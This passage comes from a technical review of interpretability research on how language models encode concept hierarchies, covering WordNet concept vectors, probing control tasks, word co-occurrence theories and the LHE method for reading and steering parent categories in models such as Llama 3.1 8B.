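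Cosines near zero mean that mammals, for example, score about as high on the "animal" vector as other animals do, so the subcategories are about equally typical of the parent category. This is still a real finding about the model, though more modest than finding a geometric code for hierarchy. Nava and Wyart offer another explanation of the hierarchical geometry, based on how often words occur near one another.

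Shuffling is more informative about the similarity between siblings than about the similarity between parents and children. After shuffling, a 100-word child still has a cosine of about 0.71 with its 200-word parent, because half of the parent's words are the child's, so high similarity between them is poor evidence about the model's representations. Siblings with no words in common should have a cosine near zero after shuffling, and Park and colleagues found that the similarity between siblings did disappear. The shuffle keeps the word lists, so it also controls for words that siblings share, such as "chicken" in "bird" and "food". The resemblance between "mammal" and "bird" therefore comes from the vectors rather than the lists.

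The held-out scores and the sibling similarities hold up best against random and shuffled categories. The right angles with separate samples also hold up, but with a weaker interpretation. Even these results only rule out a random arrangement. Lee and colleagues note that statistical tests of the linear representation hypothesis have the same limit, because rejecting a particular random model doesn't establish that the vectors have a linear structure.

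### Control tasks

A complete shuffle removes similarities in grammar and word form as well as the link between a word and its meaning. The words under "mammal" are all nouns, and the list contains several forms of the same noun. After a shuffle, "dog" and "dogs" have unrelated vectors, and nouns no longer resemble each other more than they resemble punctuation. Real categories could therefore outperform this control partly because of grammar or word forms. A stricter control would keep these features and randomise only the category.

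*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) turned this idea into a general method. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their control task gave each word a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, with tags drawn at about the same frequencies as in the real data. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

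| Vectors | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

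The linear probe and the larger neural network did almost equally well on the real tags, but the network could memorise far more. Dropout, the most common way to restrain such networks, didn't consistently reduce this memorisation. Even the linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so linearity alone doesn't prevent memorisation.

The comparison with untrained layers is relevant to the critics' untrained vectors. Probes on ELMo's second layer were barely more accurate than probes on untrained layers, but the selectivity scores suggest that the two reached similar accuracy in different ways. Probes on the untrained layers could rely on word identity, which was less accessible in the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang inferred that the trained layer's accuracy must come from something else. An untrained baseline that matches the real result is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove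 that the two results have the same cause.

Hewitt and Liang's method needs a change before it can work for WordNet. Their test sentences mostly contain words the probe saw in training, so a probe can score well by memorising each word's random label. On held-out words, any probe would score at chance, because a new word's random label is unpredictable. However, one can give every form of a noun the same random label. If a probe trained on "dog" and "Dogs" can then predict the label for "dogs", the control measures how much word forms leak between the training and test data. Subtracting that effect would give a fairer estimate of how well the vector for "mammal" generalises.

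Recent work also designs controls around irrelevant patterns a probe might exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when inserted elsewhere. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, so position can't explain why probes score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this second control. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probes on LLaMA 3.1 8B beat it by an average of 0.284, and those on Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.263. A WordNet test could similarly shuffle vectors only among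 nouns of about the same frequency, keeping all forms of a noun together.

Repeating the shuffle also helps, because a single shuffle can produce an unusually high or low accuracy by chance. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten permutations with each of three training seeds. On a task where guessing gives 0.5 accuracy, the average control accuracies stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached at least 0.9997, a gap so large that it hardly matters how one measures it.

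Low selectivity doesn't always mean that a probe is flawed. The control assumes that hidden states contain no information about random labels, but they do contain information about word identity, which determines those labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a model by prompting it, found an accuracy of 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below the accuracy on real ones. This made its probe the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments had suggested that it was the best. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, nevertheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the vectors genuinely encode a property.

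*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors. This number depends on how hard the rule is to learn as well as how many mistakes it makes, so memorising random labels takes many bits even when the final accuracy is high. The paper reports that, unlike control tasks, this approach doesn't require tuning the probes.

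### Memorising typical hypernyms

Hypernym pairs also allow memorisation. In 2015, Omer Levy and co-authors examined classifiers that use the vectors of two words to predict whether the second is a hypernym of the first. If the training data contain "dog–animal", "cat–animal" and "cow–animal" as correct pairs, a classifier can learn that "animal" is a typical hypernym and accept any pair ending in it. The classifier may never compare the two words. Levy and co-authors called this lexical memorisation.

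For a linear classifier that reads the two vectors side by side, this is a mathematical limitation. Its score for a pair (x, y) is a · x + b · y + k, where a and b are lists of weights and k is a constant. It follows that

score(dog, animal) + score(chair, furniture) = score(dog, furniture) + score(chair, animal)

If the classifier accepts pairs that score above zero, and it accepts both "dog–animal" and "chair–furniture", the sum of their scores is positive. The scores of "dog–furniture" and "chair–animal" have the same sum, so at least one of them must also be positive, and the classifier accepts that wrong pair too. Training can't fix this, because the score has no term that depends on both words together.

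Researchers commonly keep any word from appearing in both the training and the test data, so that a classifier cannot succeed by memorising that "animal" is often a hypernym. This removes many pairs, however, because a few broad categories are the hypernyms of most nouns. It also helps to include mismatched pairs, such as "chair–animal", among the wrong answers. A classifier can reject a random pair such as "dog–Tuesday" merely because "Tuesday" is an unlikely hypernym. "Chair–animal" is harder to reject because "animal" is a hypernym of other words. Mismatched pairs are easy to generate from a taxonomy by combining a word from one branch with a parent from another.

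## How far word co-occurrence explains the geometry

Gemma's near-right angles persist in the control with separate samples, so the real vectors have some property that needs explaining. Nava and Wyart attribute the pattern to the text models learn from. Words for closely related kinds tend to appear near each other, so "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism". They argue that this tendency alone is enough to arrange word vectors hierarchically. If so, the same geometry should appear in word embeddings, which are far simpler than a language model.

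### Measuring co-occurrence

Let P<sub>ij</sub> be the probability that a randomly drawn pair of neighbouring words consists of i and j, and let P<sub>i</sub> be the overall frequency of i in such pairs. If words were scattered at random, P<sub>ij</sub> would equal P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>. The normalised co-occurrence statistic measures the departure from this:

M*<sub>ij</sub> = (P<sub>ij</sub> − P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>) / [½ (P<sub>ij</sub> + P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>)]

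The co-occurrence measure is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they do so three times as often, and −2 when they never do. It can't exceed 2. When it is near zero, it almost equals an older measure, pointwise mutual information, which is log(P<sub>ij</sub> / P<sub>i</sub>P<sub>j</sub>).

Nava and Wyart computed M* from the English Wikipedia of November 2023. They deleted everything except WordNet nouns and counted two nouns as neighbours if they were at most 16 places apart in what remained, giving closer pairs more weight. Then they averaged M* over pairs of words at each distance d, the number of links between the words in their contracted version of WordNet. The averages fell roughly exponentially:

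f(d) = α · exp(−β · d), with α = 1.967 and β = 1.235

| Links apart | Example | f(d) | Frequency relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | flower, flower | 1.967 | about 120 times |
| 1 | plant, flower | 0.572 | 1.8 times |
| 2 | flower, tree | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | plant, bird | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | flower, bird | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The curve shows the average for pairs at each distance. The published error bands show the uncertainty of each average, and this uncertainty can be small even if individual pairs at the same distance differ widely. The curve and error bands therefore do not establish whether the averages are regular enough to shape real word vectors.

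Word2vec, a 2013 word-embedding method that learns from neighbouring words, links co-occurrence counts to vectors. Under a simplified version of its training objective, the dot product of two word vectors approximates their entry in M*. One can therefore compute the word vectors from the eigenvectors of M*, the lists of numbers that multiplication by the matrix only rescales. The scale factor is the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, called the leading components, account for most of the differences between words.

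### The organism tree

Nava and Wyart illustrate the theory with seven words. "Organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, "flower" and "tree" are under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are under "animal". Filling in the matrix takes only the distances and the fitted curve. Four of its seven rows are:

| | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
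| organism | 1.967 | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| plant | 0.572 | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.572 | 0.572 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| flower | 0.166 | 0.572 | 0.048 | 1.967 | 0.166 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| bird | 0.166 | 0.048 | 0.572 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1.967 | 0.166 |

If we swap the whole plant branch with the whole animal branch, no distance changes, so the matrix stays the same. This symmetry determines what the eigenvectors look like. Take a list of numbers that contrasts the two branches, with a for "plant", b for "flower" and "tree", −a for "animal", −b for "bird" and "fish", and 0 for "organism". When we multiply it by the matrix, the entry for "organism" stays 0, because "organism" is equally far from both branches and their contributions cancel. The entries for "plant" and "flower" become

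plant: (1.967 − 0.166) a + 2 (0.572 − 0.048) b = 1.80a + 1.05b

flower: (0.572 − 0.048) a + (1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014) b = 0.52a + 2.11b

and the animal branch gets the same numbers with a minus sign. With a = 1.15 and b = 1, both entries grow by a factor of 2.71. The contrast between plants and animals is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.71.

A finer split has 1 for "flower", −1 for "tree" and 0 for everything else. The other five words are each as far from "flower" as from "tree", so multiplying by the matrix leaves their entries at zero, and the entry for "flower" becomes 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. The contrast between "bird" and "fish" has the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two contrasts is also an eigenvector. A component in real data may therefore separate "flower" and "bird" from "tree" and "fish".

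The largest eigenvalue, 3.47, has an eigenvector that is positive for every word, so it separates no branches. The plant-animal split has the next largest eigenvalue, followed by the two finer splits. The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones because the similarity between words in the same branch, such as "flower" and "tree", adds to the contrast between plants and animals but reduces the contrast between the two words.

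Nava and Wyart prove that this holds for larger trees in which every word above the bottom level has the same number of children. If M* depends only on distance, each eigenvector can be chosen so that it either varies only by level or contrasts the branches below a single word. If f is also positive and decreasing, even if it isn't exponential, the leading contrasts run from broad to fine. WordNet's irregular branches break the symmetry, so the theorems hold only approximately for most of the hierarchy.

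### Tests on sampled trees

To test the theory, Nava and Wyart sampled binary subtrees of WordNet with three levels below the root, or 15 words each. For every tree they compared the matrix predicted by f with the matrix of dot products between the words' actual vectors. Ties make single eigenvectors unstable, so they compared the spaces spanned by the top k:

g(k) = (1/k) ‖U<sub>k</sub>ᵀ V<sub>k</sub>‖<sub>F</sub>²

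The columns of U<sub>k</sub> are the top k eigenvectors of the actual matrix, the columns of V<sub>k</sub> are those of the predicted matrix, and ‖·‖<sub>F</sub> is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If the two sets of columns span the same space, g(k) is 1. If they span two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles, g(2) is 0.5. A random space scores k/15 on average. Summing g(k) − k/15 over all k gives one score per tree, which would be 7 for perfect agreement.

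They ran the comparison on word2vec-style vectors computed directly from M* and on Gemma-2B's whitened unembedding vectors. For one control, they shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. For a stricter one, they kept each tree's 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree. Across up to 5,000 trees for each of the 21 possible roots, both kinds of vectors matched the predictions better than either control did. The match also held for Gemma without whitening, and when they replaced the exponential curve with a power law. It was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and of Llama-3.2-1B, another small model.

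The word2vec vectors and the fitted curve come from the same matrix, so the result shows only that variation between individual pairs doesn't obscure the average pattern. Gemma provides a more independent test because its vectors come from training a language model on other text. But the thousands of trees under one root share many words, so they provide far fewer separate confirmations than there are trees.

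The test also can't distinguish this theory from that of Park and colleagues. The symmetry argument works for any matrix that stays the same when sibling branches are swapped, and a hierarchy built from orthogonal steps has the same symmetry. Suppose "organism" is a vector of length one and each step down the seven-word tree adds a new vector of length one, at right angles to all the others. The plant-animal split then has an eigenvalue of 3.73 and the flower-tree split an eigenvalue of 1, so the broad split again comes first.

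The two geometries differ in how similar particular words are. With orthogonal steps, "flower" has the same dot product with "tree" as with "plant", because both pairs share every step down to "plant". Under the fitted curve, the values are 0.166 with "tree" and 0.572 with "plant". In the Wikipedia counts, distance still mattered among pairs whose lowest common ancestor was at the same depth, which fits the curve. Repeating this check on Gemma's vectors would be more informative than another alignment score, but it wouldn't be decisive, because the theory of Park and colleagues concerns vectors estimated from whole categories and constrains single words less.

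### Right angles from the curve alone

The most direct challenge to a functional reading of the right angles comes from word vectors made without a language model. Nava and Wyart built these vectors from the fitted curve and the WordNet distances. They then estimated concept vectors with Park and colleagues' method, using separate samples for parent and child. The difference between the child and parent vectors was nearly orthogonal to the parent vector, as in Gemma. Held-out members of a category also scored higher on its vector than random words did, although the artificial results were more scattered than Gemma's.

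With randomly chosen parents, the angles were far from 90 degrees, but the subtraction alone would cause that. Near-right angles that persist with separate samples, as Gemma's do, are more telling. In these vectors, the cosine between two words d links apart is roughly exp(−1.235d), which gives 0.29 for a word and its parent and 0.08 for siblings. That is about the weak resemblance between related words that can hide the effect of separate samples. It falls below 0.01 at four links, so it should help more with narrow categories than with broad ones.

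The angles computed from the curve aren't exactly 90 degrees, even without noise. If we average the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish" in the seven-word tree, the cosine between that average and the step from it to "bird" is about −0.04. Under the theory of Park and colleagues, such a deviation is an imperfection, but under the co-occurrence theory there is no reason to expect a cosine of exactly zero. It would be hard to measure Gemma's angles precisely enough to tell the two theories apart, because many concepts have only a few dozen words.

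### Origin and use

If a taxonomy closely tracks co-occurrence, finding its geometry in a model can't show that the model has machinery for handling hierarchies. The word2vec-style vectors, which come from a table of counts, show the same broad-to-fine pattern even though they have no layers and perform no classification. A test that both the model and these vectors pass is evidence of little beyond how the vectors are arranged.

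Nava and Wyart's evidence supports the claim that function *need not* drive the organisation, which is weaker than their conclusion that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their theorems cover word2vec-style embeddings, and they acknowledge that extending the theory to transformer training remains a challenge. A language model learns to predict words, and it may arrive at this organisation because it improves those predictions. In that case, both the statistics and the function would be part of the explanation.

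Geometry that comes from word statistics can still be real and useful to a model. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the circular arrangement of months in models' representations from how often pairs of months occur together. They also cite work in which language models use such circles for modular addition, such as finding the month five months after November, and use curved arrangements to decide where to break a line of text. Only interventions can show whether models also use the geometry of a hierarchy.

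### Why other concepts become linear

The explanation for hierarchies extends an earlier one for word pairs. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. These effects multiply in the co-occurrence probabilities, so they add in the logarithm, and "king" minus "man" plus "woman" exactly equals "queen". The model assumes that attributes combine freely, which isn't true in a hierarchy, and they left hierarchical attributes as an open question.

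These theories concern embeddings built from counts, but a language model learns by predicting the next token. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) connects the two by arguing that concepts emerge during this training as principal components of the data's statistics.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give a different reason, which also depends on the training method. In their setup, a text determines some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender. When the text determines that the gender is male, the language model has to favour "king" over "queen" and "man" over "woman", and when it is female, both preferences reverse. Each word pair therefore poses the same classification problem. Gradient descent, the standard procedure for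 adjusting a network's weights, pushes the difference between the two words' vectors in every pair towards the same direction, the one that separates the two kinds of text by the widest margin. The proof assumes that the hidden states stay fixed, but they change in real training.

That proof predicts perfectly parallel differences after unlimited training. Real networks often stop short of this, and Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out by how much in a simple linear network that learns about coloured shapes. They measure the cosine between the step from circle to square for red objects and the same step for blue objects. Training ends with a cosine of

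(1 − √(ν<sub>x</sub>ν<sub>y</sub>)) / (1 + √(ν<sub>x</sub>ν<sub>y</sub>))

where ν<sub>x</sub> is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to that of shape itself, and ν<sub>y</sub> is the same ratio in the targets the network learns to produce. If the ratios are 0.25 and 0.04, the cosine ends at 0.82. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets are free of the interaction. How linear a concept becomes therefore depends on the data, and partial linearity is an expected outcome rather than a failure of training. Yang and colleagues also show that the nonlinear steps in ordinary networks weaken the alignment, and that removing them helped probes generalise in Gemma 4, a recent model from Google.

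### Data that could separate the accounts

A test of whether co-occurrence explains the geometry has to control for shared neighbours, the words that two terms both appear with, as well as for direct pairs. If the geometry survived in hierarchies whose members rarely appear together, that would rule out only direct co-occurrence as its cause. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur with different months and carry enough information about the seasons to restore the circle. Korchinski and colleagues likewise removed the direct pairs behind each analogy and lost little accuracy. In a hierarchy, "heron" and "vertebrate" may rarely appear in the same sentence, but both could appear with words like "skeleton" and "species".

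The shared neighbours can also be images. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) study CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. In their theory, each picture has one caption, so a picture of a labrador may be labelled "labrador", "dog" or "animal". Training pulls each label's vector towards the average of its pictures' vectors, so the labels take on the pictures' arrangement without appearing together.

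The pictures partly follow the hierarchy before any training. Nguyen and colleagues measured the share of concepts outside a category that resemble it at least as much as its least similar members do, excluding outliers. For raw pixels this share was 26.5%, compared with 51.0% with a shuffled hierarchy. For the trained image vectors it was 3.0%, compared with 32.9%. The label vectors became hierarchical only through training.

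A better design would use words for which taxonomy and co-occurrence disagree. Whales are mammals, for example, but texts about them often mention fish, ships and the sea. Researchers could collect many such cases and test whether similarity in the model still follows WordNet among pairs of words with equal M* and equally similar neighbours, and whether it follows M* among pairs at the same distance in WordNet. If taxonomy did not help predict similarity once co-occurrence was held fixed, that would strongly support the statistical account. If it did help, the model would have learned about kinds from more than co-occurrence, perhaps from sentences that state what a whale is.

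Artificial languages give tighter control, and early results suggest that simple co-occurrence doesn't fully explain the geometry. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on inputs such as "768 dark_red small_circle", each followed by a single label such as "red_circle". No two inputs with different labels shared a next token. The models still grouped inputs by colour and shape early in training, and spaced all the labels equally far apart only later, given enough capacity and time. However, "dark_red" still preceded several different red labels, so some word-level statistics remained. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports geometric structure even when a model memorises isolated facts with no statistical redundancy, and leaves the cause open.

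Another way to remove the co-occurrence statistics is to invent the hierarchy in the prompt. A prompt could contain the sentences "A dax is a kind of wug" and "A wug is a kind of tool", using words that never appeared, and so never co-occurred, in the training text. If the hidden states then placed "dax" below "wug" as they place "heron" below "bird", the model would have built that relation from the prompt, which a table with one fixed vector per word couldn't do. There is some evidence that context reshapes this kind of geometry. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder from layer to layer.

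## Testing hierarchies inside the network, on names and entities

The WordNet tests on unembedding vectors ignore context and cover only single-token words. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) found that most models have single tokens for fewer than 1% of the entries in Open Multilingual WordNet, which links WordNet's synsets to words in other languages. But words and names that span several tokens still have hidden states, which depend on context.

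The hidden state at a name's last token is a sensible place to look for its category. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that, in early layers, the hidden state at the last token of a name such as "Neil Young" loses information about the individual tokens, which suggests that the model has merged them into one unit. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took the hidden states at the last tokens of multi-token words in Llama 2 7B and inserted each into a new prompt to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time, but for 23% of the words, no layer's hidden state was enough to recover the word. A test may therefore fail to find a name's category because the model has not assembled the name at that position.

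### From Tokyo to Japan

Sakata and colleagues test hierarchies at this position with a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE). It approximates the model's own computation from a child, such as "Tokyo", to its parent, "Japan". Let s be the hidden state at the last token of the child's name, and F(s) the hidden state that the model computes for the parent's name at a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, s comes from layer 12 and F(s) from layer 21. The layers in between are far from linear, but close to any particular input s₀ we can approximate them with a linear formula:

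F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Js + b, where b = F(s₀) − Js₀

J is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output number changes as the j-th input number changes. A map of the form Js + b is called affine.

*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of averaging J and b over several examples of a relation. Suppose, for example, that the model's computation just squared a number s. The approximation at s = 3 is 6s − 9 and the one at s = 5 is 10s − 25, so their average is 8s − 17. At s = 4 this gives 15, close to the true value of 16, but at s = 10 it gives 63 instead of 100. The average is useful only if the computation is nearly affine over the inputs where it is used.

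Llama 3.1 8B's Jacobian has about 17 million entries, far too many for a regression to estimate from eight examples. But each example gives a complete Jacobian, because the slopes come from the model's own weights. This also reduces the risk of memorisation, since LHE doesn't fit the map to a list of labels.

LHE must invert the map to get a vector for each parent. An exact inverse would amplify noise. If the map multiplies one direction by 10 and another by 0.01, an error of 0.1 in both outputs becomes 0.01 in the first direction and 10 in the second. LHE therefore uses a low-rank inverse, written W†, which keeps only the directions that the averaged matrix W stretches most. For Llama 3.1 8B, it keeps 160 of 4,096 directions.

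The whole procedure for Tokyo is as follows:

1. Give the model multiple-choice questions about cities outside Asia and Africa, such as Paris, each after five solved examples. For each city, record its hidden state at layer 12 and the average hidden state over the tokens of its country's name at layer 21.
2. Compute the Jacobian and the constant for eight such pairs and average them to get W and b.
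3. Take the layer-21 hidden states o for "Japan" from questions about Japanese cities, and map each one back with W†(o − b).
4. Average the results and scale the average to length one. This is the vector for "part of Japan".
5. Compute the dot product of Tokyo's layer-12 hidden state with the vector for each candidate country. The country with the largest product is the prediction.

Steering uses the same vectors. To move Tokyo from Japan to France, Sakata and colleagues change the hidden state h at the last token of "Tokyo" in every layer:

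h ← h + β‖h‖(v<sub>France</sub> − v<sub>Japan</sub>)

With β = 0.085, the value chosen for Llama 3.1 8B, the push is about 12% as long as the hidden state if the two country vectors are at right angles. The push succeeds if "France" becomes more probable than "Japan" as the answer. For names with several tokens, the comparison uses the probability of each name's least likely token.

### Five hierarchies

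Sakata and colleagues assembled hierarchies in five domains and gave every entry exactly one parent, so researchers don't have to choose between parents as they do with WordNet.

| Domain | Example | Entries at the lowest level | Kept for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Tokyo → Japan → Eastern Asia → Asia | 27,971 | 25,037 |
| Research topics | Information Retrieval and Search Behavior → Information Systems → Computer Science | 4,464 | 1,959 |
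| Persons | Lionel Messi → soccer player → athlete | 224 | 202 |
| Organisations | Toyota → automotive company → company | 235 | 196 |
| Organisms | panther → Carnivora → mammal | 461 | 389 |

The arrows stand for different relations. Tokyo is part of Japan, Messi is an individual soccer player, and a soccer player is a kind of athlete. WordNet's compilers eventually separated individuals from kinds, and LHE partly does so because it estimates a separate map for each level of each domain.

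The locations come from the United Nations' division of the world into regions, and the research topics from OpenAlex, a catalogue of academic work. For persons and organisations, GPT-5 proposed the entries, and Sakata and colleagues kept those that exist in Wikidata, a public database. The Wikidata check confirms that a person or organisation is real, but not that GPT-5 put it in the right category.

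The last column of the table counts the entries whose parent the model chose correctly in a multiple-choice test. The other entries are filtered out, because if a model doesn't know which country a town is in, its hidden states can't be expected to show it. This filter removes more than half of the research topics, so the results for that domain cover only the better-known ones. Some lucky guesses also pass the filter. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (Chanin, Hunter and Camburu, 2023), which LHE extends, notes that the older model GPT-J names Clint Eastwood as the father of almost any invented person called Eastwood.

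### Holding out whole continents

Sakata and colleagues split each hierarchy into training and test branches just below the root. In the location domain, they estimate the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania, then test them on Asia and Africa.

Chanin and colleagues had used a looser split, in which every country in the test also had at least one city in the training data. A classifier could therefore learn from Paris what French cities have in common and apply it to Lyon. Holding out words prevents some of this. In *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015), the best classifier scored 0.960 out of 1 on a random split of one set of word pairs, and a classifier given only the proposed hypernym did just as well. The best score fell to 0.665 when no word could appear in both the training and test data.

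Even a word-level split leaves related words in both the training and test sets. A researcher could hold out "Tokyo" and "Japan" and still train on "Seoul" and "South Korea", so the map might rely on features specific to East Asia. Holding out all Asian places tests whether the map works on cities and countries unlike those it was trained on.

The split applies fully to the map from cities to countries but only partly to the country vectors, because LHE still needs some questions with "Japan" as the answer to compute Japan's vector. A success therefore shows that a map estimated on other continents can turn the model's representation of "Japan" into a direction that identifies Japanese cities, but not that LHE could identify them without any examples from Japan.

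### Accuracy and steering

Sakata and colleagues compared LHE with two simpler ways of finding a vector for each parent. One averages the hidden states of the parent's children, and the other uses a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates groups by the widest possible margin. The scores for Llama 3.1 8B are averages over the five domains.

| Method | Accuracy | Steering success |
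|---|---|---|
| Average of the children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| LHE | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The support vector machine can't predict labels it has never seen, so its training data included some of the test branches, which gave it an advantage. LHE was still more accurate in all 20 combinations of model and domain, and it had the highest steering success in 18. A small nonlinear network trained to predict the parent's hidden state reached an accuracy of only 0.34, but it may have had too little data, so its low accuracy isn't much evidence that the relation itself is linear.

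The average accuracy combines tasks of very different difficulty. There are at most five continents to choose from, but a city could be in any of dozens of countries. LHE also reads each level separately, so its answers can contradict each other. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but also in Eastern Asia. It correctly put dolphins under Cetacea, but then under fish instead of mammals. The dolphin error would be expected if co-occurrence shaped the vectors, though one example can't establish the cause.

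As a control, Sakata and colleagues kept the fitted maps and shuffled the correct answers among the test items. Across the four models, accuracy fell from 0.74–0.84 to 0.007–0.018. They conclude that LHE recovers particular parents and doesn't merely tell lower levels from higher ones. However, the shuffle gave every item a wrong parent, so every correct prediction became an error. A method with an accuracy of 0.75 could score at most 0.25 after such a shuffle, even if it had memorised its answers. A stricter control would shuffle the labels before estimating the maps and vectors, then measure how well the method could reproduce the shuffled labels.

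The control for steering is more informative. When Sakata and colleagues replaced each push with one of the same length in a random direction, steering success on Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.56 to 0.0014, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain the effect. LHE's pushes were also reasonably specific. A push meant to move cities from Japan to France, for example, could also spoil answers about cities in other countries. LHE's pushes spoiled 21% of previously correct answers about other categories, compared with 19% for the support vector machine, a small difference next to the gain in steering.

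Success here means only that the new parent ranks above the old one. In a related test with several answer options, the intended parent came first in 31.1% of cases after the push, up from 1.0% before. The steering score also depends heavily on the form of the prompt. When Sakata and colleagues used sentences such as "Tokyo is part of" instead of multiple-choice questions, the average steering success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.56 to 0.80, while accuracy rose only from 0.75 to 0.79.

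The success rate also depends on the layer where the intervention starts. Changing only layers 1 to 10 gave a success rate of 0.40, while changing only layers 12 to 21 gave 0.04, even though the vectors come from layer 12. By that layer, the model may already have copied the relevant information from "Tokyo" to later positions in the text. The experiment shows that the model responds to the vector when it is applied early enough, but not that the model uses the hidden state at layer 12 in particular.

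### Readable but hard to steer

On some models and domains, LHE finds the right parent but can't change the answer. The next table uses only the examples that all four models answered correctly, so its scores differ slightly from the averages above.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, steering | Qwen3 14B, accuracy | Qwen3 14B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
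| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Qwen3 14B's hidden states are about as easy to read as Llama's, but steering changes its answers much less, even though Sakata and colleagues used a larger β (0.125). Research topics were hard to steer in all four models, with success rates between 12% and 19%. How hard they are to steer is uncertain, because the success rate in Llama 3.1 8B was 33% when the test used all the examples that this model had answered correctly.

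A weak steering effect may mean that the model has formed a representation but doesn't use it, though it could also have other causes. Chanin and colleagues point to evidence that models sometimes don't store a fact at the subject's position, and attention instead adds it directly at the position where the answer appears. Steering at "Tokyo" would then miss part of the computation. In a starker example from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer from 0 to 25, but steering in the early layers had no effect. The paper attributes successful steering to whether a concept's direction lines up with the directions the model uses to produce its output.

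Instruction tuning can widen the gap between how accurately the hierarchy can be read from the network and how well steering changes the answer. In the instruction-tuned versions of two Llama models, accuracy was 0.04–0.05 lower than in the original versions, while steering success was 0.07–0.10 lower.

### Separate directions for separate domains

If models had one general mechanism for moving from a child to its parent, a map estimated on animals should also work on cities. Sakata and colleagues tested this by using the same map across levels, domains or both.

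| Maps for Llama 3.1 8B | Number | Accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everything | 1 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| One per level | 3 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| One per domain | 5 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| One per domain and level | 12 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The shared maps had a slight disadvantage because their training data included facts the model got wrong. Even so, sharing a map across domains clearly hurt steering more than sharing one across levels. When Sakata and colleagues estimated a map on one domain and tested it on another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but steering success fell sharply, to nearly zero for some pairs of domains. The directions the maps respond to most also overlapped less between domains, by the same measure Nava and Wyart used to compare sets of eigenvectors.

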